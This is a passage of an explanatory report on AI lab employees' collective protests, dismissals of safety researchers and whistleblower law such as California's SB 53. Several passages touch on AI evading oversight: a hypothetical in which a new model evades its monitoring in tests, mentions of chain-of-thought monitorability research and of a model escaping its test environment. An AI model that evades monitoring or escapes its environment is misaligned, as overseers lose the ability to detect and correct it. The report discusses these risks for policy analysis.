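The signers were addressing the government, which has done little of what they asked. In mid-September, Donald Trump insisted that he was not playing down the risks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). By early December, the United States was not known to have backed the kind of international effort the signers wanted.

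### When collective action works

Staff have done best when they were hard to replace and made a narrow demand. OpenAI's employees in 2023 mainly wanted Altman back, and the Maven protesters wanted Google out of one contract. In both cases everyone could see whether management had complied.

Neither scarce skills nor disruption is enough by itself to give staff leverage. DeepMind's researchers are among the most sought-after in the world, but their 2024 letter came without a credible threat to leave together. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract. The protesters were few, and Google could replace most of them.

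A broad demand attracts more signers but makes it easier for executives to agree without doing anything. *Pacing the Frontier* had twice as many signers as *We Will Not Be Divided*, but a company could ignore it without breaking a promise. A petition could ask for both a general policy and one specific step, such as an outside review before a named training run resumes, though it would probably lose some signatures.

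A staff campaign looks more powerful than it is when executives already agree with it. Their support can still help staff, because a chief executive can cite the petition to investors who want to move faster. But only campaigns that executives resist can show how much power staff have over them, and recent campaigns like that have mostly failed.

Staff may also be losing some of their bargaining power as the models they build do more of their work. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code, Axios reported. In the formula above, *c* falls if AI can do much of a departing engineer's work, but it might rise for the few people who direct the AI systems. The power to refuse could therefore shift from large teams to small ones.

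### Nobody elected the staff

One objection is that lab employees have no mandate to decide how a country uses AI. Nobody outside the company chose them, they are richer than most of the people affected, and many own shares. Critics of *Pacing the Frontier* suspected the big labs of wanting rules that would keep smaller competitors out. A military might reasonably object to engineers in London deciding which weapons it can have.

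Korbak and colleagues answer that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". This is a good reason to listen to those staff when they describe a model they have tested. The public didn't elect them, but it didn't elect executives or directors either. A petition leaves the decision with someone else, so it needs less of a mandate than a strike that stops a project.

But staff can know about a risk early and still misjudge it. The OpenAI staff who noticed suspicious activity before the Hugging Face break-in thought the test could continue. Expertise also helps less with moral questions. An engineer may know better than a minister how often a targeting system makes mistakes, but has no special knowledge of whether a war is just.

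The objection that staff are acting out of self-interest is weaker against the DeepMind campaign than against the petition. A worldwide slowdown could protect the value of shares in today's leading labs, but DeepMind's organisers stand to gain little money from refusing military work and could damage their careers.

Readers can best judge a staff warning by the evidence behind it, but an open letter can rarely include that evidence because test results and security incidents are usually confidential. As a result, 394 OpenAI employees could tell the public that they were worried, but not much about what they had seen.

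## Individual dissent, dismissal and whistleblower law

An employee who has seen something specific, such as an alarming test result, usually has to decide alone whom to tell. American law protects reports to some people but not others, and an employee who chooses wrongly can lose their job and much of their equity. In October 2026, OpenAI and three safety researchers it had just fired argued publicly over whether the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information or had simply been doing their work.

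### Whom an employee can tell

| Route | What it can achieve | Main risk to the employee |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | A quick fix, or a warning to executives | A stalled career if the manager disagrees |
| Internal hotline | An investigation, sometimes without giving a name | Colleagues may guess who made the report |
| Board committee | Changes to a model, or a halt to its release | Executives may resent being bypassed |
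| Outside evaluator | An independent check of the evidence | Dismissal for sharing confidential information |
| Regulator | Demands for records, a lawsuit or a fine | Years in court if the lab retaliates anyway |
| Press | Pressure from customers, the public and lawmakers | Dismissal and perhaps a lawsuit, with very little protection |

Managers and executives can act fastest, but they can also hear a concern and go ahead anyway. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, says he tried to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon by sending Demis Hassabis 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures. According to *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026), Turner testified that Google signed the deal while its senior policy staff were still reviewing the 25 pages.

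OpenAI and Anthropic both accept anonymous reports. Anonymity protects an employee well when hundreds of people could have made the report. But if only four people saw a dangerous test result, the company may be able to work out which of them reported it.

A board committee such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can overrule executives, and an employee may tell directors things that management has not. An outside evaluator cannot overrule executives, but it can judge whether the employee has read the evidence correctly. However, the evaluator usually works for the lab under a contract and needs the lab's goodwill to keep its access.

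### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the security memo

In April 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* says Aschenbrenner had worked on the Superalignment team and was an ally of Ilya Sutskever. The firings followed an internal investigation, but Silicon UK said it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

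In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. He said he shared it with some of the directors after a security incident, and human resources then gave him a formal warning.

Months later OpenAI fired him. He said the main official reason was a different document, a set of ideas about preparing for AGI that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He said he had checked it for sensitive material first and that staff often shared documents this way. But he also said the company told him the security memo was why he was being fired rather than just warned.

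OpenAI later told The New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure. Neither side is known to have published the document, so outsiders cannot judge how confidential it was. OpenAI may also have had a real complaint about the document and punished him more harshly because of the memo. If Aschenbrenner's account is right, the warning is more troubling than the dismissal, because he received it for telling directors about a risk to the company they were supposed to oversee.

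### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough, because it focuses on illegal conduct and many of the dangers that worried them were legal. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

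- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let current and former staff raise concerns publicly as well as with those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

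The last request went furthest, since it asked companies to tolerate some leaks. It would also have been hard to apply, because an employee may think a reporting route has failed when managers have looked into the concern and honestly disagreed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a signer who had left OpenAI that spring, told Fortune (2024) in August of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about AGI's risks. He also said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment.

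### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic and testifies

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and explained why in seven social media posts. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*) and accused both of gambling with people's lives. The posts had 169 million views within five days.

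Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Dario Amodei wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Four days after the resignation, Amodei argued that even an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). By then, members of Congress were calling for new rules (BNN Bloomberg, *‘AI could kill all humans’*, 2026).

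On October 5 Coxon testified before the New York City Council, voluntarily and in person, while Turner and Kokotajlo testified remotely under subpoena. Coxon told the council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. He also said that AI now writes most of the code at the labs and that staff no longer review it very carefully, a claim that would be much easier to check.

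Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who heads the team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, to the New York City Council. ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta answered that their systems were already improving daily life and that they were focused on safety. When the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked them to quantify the risk of a catastrophe, Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1% or 20%, because neither was acceptable. Menin called this "flippant at best". SpaceX's AI unit did not attend despite a subpoena.

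Menin and much of the press called Coxon a whistleblower, though he fits the legal sense of the word loosely. He mostly gave his judgment of the danger and is not known to have released secret documents or accused Anthropic of a specific crime. He also had no job to lose, because he had already resigned. Anthropic's friendly response is evidence that it tolerates alarming opinions, even from a current employee such as Hubinger, but it is little evidence of how the company would treat someone who gave confidential test results to an outsider.

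### OpenAI fires three safety researchers

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, allegedly for giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. They were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

Korbak and Balesni worked on "chain-of-thought monitorability", the ability to spot trouble by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Both had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine it. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases.

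OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Korbak says that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

On October 8 the three researchers published a letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. OpenAI replied the next day on X. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes the company's claim that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. OpenAI also said the investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026).

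The accusations come from several places, and OpenAI has not publicly made all of them.

| Accusation | Where it comes from | The researchers' reply |
|---|---|---|
| All three broke clear policies on sensitive information | OpenAI's statements | They followed the working norms of the time |
| They shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation | The Wall Street Journal's report | They do not believe they went beyond the mandates of their jobs |
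| Korbak communicated with METR in the wrong way | What OpenAI told Korbak, by his account | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation |
| Wang opened an executive's email | What OpenAI told Wang, by her account | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked for its removal; she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes |
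| One of them leaked news of a less monitorable model design to The Information | Rumours | None of them was the source, and the article damaged their own work |
| They shared a board-level memo | Rumours | Nobody had raised this with them, and they believe it rests on a mistake |

No specific accusation against Balesni is public. He had been trying to get several labs to commit to keeping their models monitorable. Korbak and colleagues write that he discussed this effort with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI denies this and says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

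Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak says the company gave METR as the reason when it fired him, but only verbally. Without a written record, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's reason changed, whether Korbak misunderstood it, or whether METR was one of several reasons.

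Much of the disagreement is about what the rules were. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers write that some were "being developed in real time" because the investigation had no precedent. Both could be true if the company had a clear general rule on confidentiality but no settled rule on what an investigator could tell an auditor the company had invited.

OpenAI has not published its investigation, its policies as they stood last summer, or an explanation of the additional breach. The researchers have not published their messages to METR, the material Balesni shared, or the names of the senior people they say supported the work. Both sides have reasonable grounds for withholding material. An employer that publicly discusses a former employee's conduct risks a lawsuit, and the researchers would risk a new accusation by publishing internal messages. But OpenAI could probably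 release the dated text of its policies without harming anyone's privacy, which would help settle whether the policies were clear.

OpenAI responded to parts of the letter, agreeing that keeping models monitorable requires a commitment from the whole industry, including itself. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to cut back its work with METR. OpenAI answered that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside safety assessors and would give details in the coming weeks. It is not known to have announced those contracts by early December.

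None of the three bodies that received the letter is known to have replied publicly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) still reported the same two positions on October 23. It is unclear whether the SSC could do much about a dismissal, since its known powers concern models and safety measures. But it could ask to see the investigation, and its members have good reason to, because they depend on safety staff for information and the researchers claim that those staff are now afraid to speak.

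The dispute resembles Aschenbrenner's. In both, OpenAI said the issue was how the people it fired had handled information, and they said they had removed sensitive details and followed normal practice. One explanation is that the company uses confidentiality rules against inconvenient staff. Another is that safety researchers share more than the company allows and sincerely think this is normal. Two cases, each known mainly from the parties' own accounts, are too little evidence to choose between these explanations.

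### What California's SB 53 protects

SB 53, the California law that makes large AI developers publish safety frameworks, also added whistleblower rules to the state's Labor Code. They took effect in January 2026 and apply to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The new rules protect only "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This clearly includes a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities, but may not include an engineer who trains models, as Coxon did, even though that engineer might be the first to notice a problem.

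A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53's rules, for instance by ignoring its own published framework. The belief doesn't have to be correct. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident of certain kinds.

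The law protects a disclosure only if it is made to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. A developer may not punish an employee for such a disclosure or use a contract to prevent one.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. The company must send monthly updates on its investigation to anyone who reports a concern. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in a report.

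Directors therefore receive the employee's report even if management thinks it unimportant. But they receive these reports quarterly, so if an employee reports a failed test on Monday and the company releases the model on Friday, the directors might not see the report until almost three months later.

An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers all employees but mainly protects reports of lawbreaking. The Right to Warn signers were worried about dangers that involved no lawbreaking, and SB 53 now protects reports of the most extreme of these.

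### A researcher writes to an outside evaluator

Suppose a researcher at a large Californian lab tests whether models can evade their monitoring. A new model does so several times. The researcher's manager considers the results a fluke, so the researcher emails them to an outside evaluator, and the lab fires the researcher for it. A court applying SB 53 would have to work through these questions:

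1. **Is the researcher covered?** Yes, because testing for loss of control is part of assessing the risk of critical safety incidents.
2. **Is the concern serious enough?** Possibly. The researcher would have to explain how this model could contribute to a disaster. A general worry that models are becoming harder to monitor might not be specific enough.
3. **Did the report go to someone on the law's list?** The email did not. A private evaluator is neither a government authority nor the researcher's boss, so protection for the email probably stops here, however dangerous the model is.
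4. **Did the researcher make any protected report?** Yes, if the concern is serious enough, because the researcher had already told the manager. The lab may not retaliate for that conversation.
5. **Why did the lab fire the researcher?** The researcher must show that the protected conversation probably contributed to the decision. The lab must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the researcher anyway, for legitimate and independent reasons.

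The burden of proof in the last step favours employees, but the lab could use the email to meet it. The lab would argue that it fires anyone who sends internal results to outsiders, and its case would be strong if its policy said so and it had enforced that policy before. The researcher would have a better chance if the policy was vague or the lab had ignored similar emails from people whose findings it liked.

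The researcher would have been much safer sending the same results to the attorney general, who could ask an expert to examine them. Federal trade secret law also gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover disclosures to evaluators or journalists.

A lab that hires an evaluator and assigns a researcher to work with it has authorised the researcher to share some information, but SB 53 does not determine how much. That depends on the company's instructions, which OpenAI and Korbak disagree about.

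### Washington, New York and Brussels

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. As introduced, it would protect employees and contractors nationwide, and would cover reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal an AI system. An employee who faced retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and later sue, and remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. Like SB 53, the bill focuses on reports to government and within the company, so it would not clearly protect the email to the evaluator.

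Neither chamber is known to have passed the bill as of early December 2026. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on January 3, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Until then, federal protection depends partly on whether a lab is listed on a stock exchange. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. Anthropic and SpaceX staff who think their company has misled investors about safety may now be able to use this protection.

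In New York, Menin has proposed giving whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). She also invited current staff to come forward confidentially (Chen, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, 2026). A reward would help only if it were large. The federal programme for securities fraud pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what the government collects. At those rates, a $1 million fine would bring an employee at most $300,000, much less than the $2 million in unvested shares that the engineer in the earlier example would lose if fired.

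The European Union offers broader protection on paper. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered people who report breaches of that Act. The directive covers contractors and former staff, and lets whistleblowers report directly to the authorities. It also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. This protection comes close to the Right to Warn signers' last request, though only for breaches of EU law.

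The directive probably wouldn't help a researcher employed in San Francisco by an American company. It also doesn't cover Google DeepMind's London staff, who rely on British law. Since 1999, that law has protected some reports of danger to health or safety, even if nobody has broken a rule.

### Secrecy and unclear rules

Labs have good reasons to control what their staff disclose. A detailed account of how a model escaped its test environment, or what a monitoring system tends to miss, would help an attacker. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that lets each researcher decide what to share may weaken its case against a rival that copies its methods. An individual may also misjudge how sensitive a document is, and the lab cannot make it secret again after it is released.

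OpenAI's statement also said that the company could not do its work without trust. Executives who expect leaks will put less in writing and invite fewer people to meetings, and safety staff might be among the first they leave out. Having fewer written records would also hurt the directors, who rely on them.

These arguments justify strict rules, but not unclear ones. Suppose a safety researcher with $2 million in unvested equity wants an outside expert's opinion on a worrying result. If the rules leave a 5% chance that the company will later treat the conversation as misconduct, the researcher's expected loss is $100,000 in equity, before counting lost salary or reputation. Almost all of the benefit goes to other people, so many researchers would keep quiet, even if the company would have been glad for them to ask.

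It is hard to know whether OpenAI's staff have become quieter. The main evidence comes from people in a dispute with the company, and conversations that never took place leave no record. Directors are best placed to find out, because SB 53 entitles them to see the reports made through the anonymous channel. They could compare the number of reports before and after October 2026, although a drop could also mean there was less to report.

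The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. A lab could list which kinds of results staff may share, with which evaluators and after whose approval, and promise to answer requests within a few days. Such a list would remove most of the 5% risk in the example. It would also help the lab show a court that it protects its secrets, and make it easier to prove misconduct when somebody breaks the rules.
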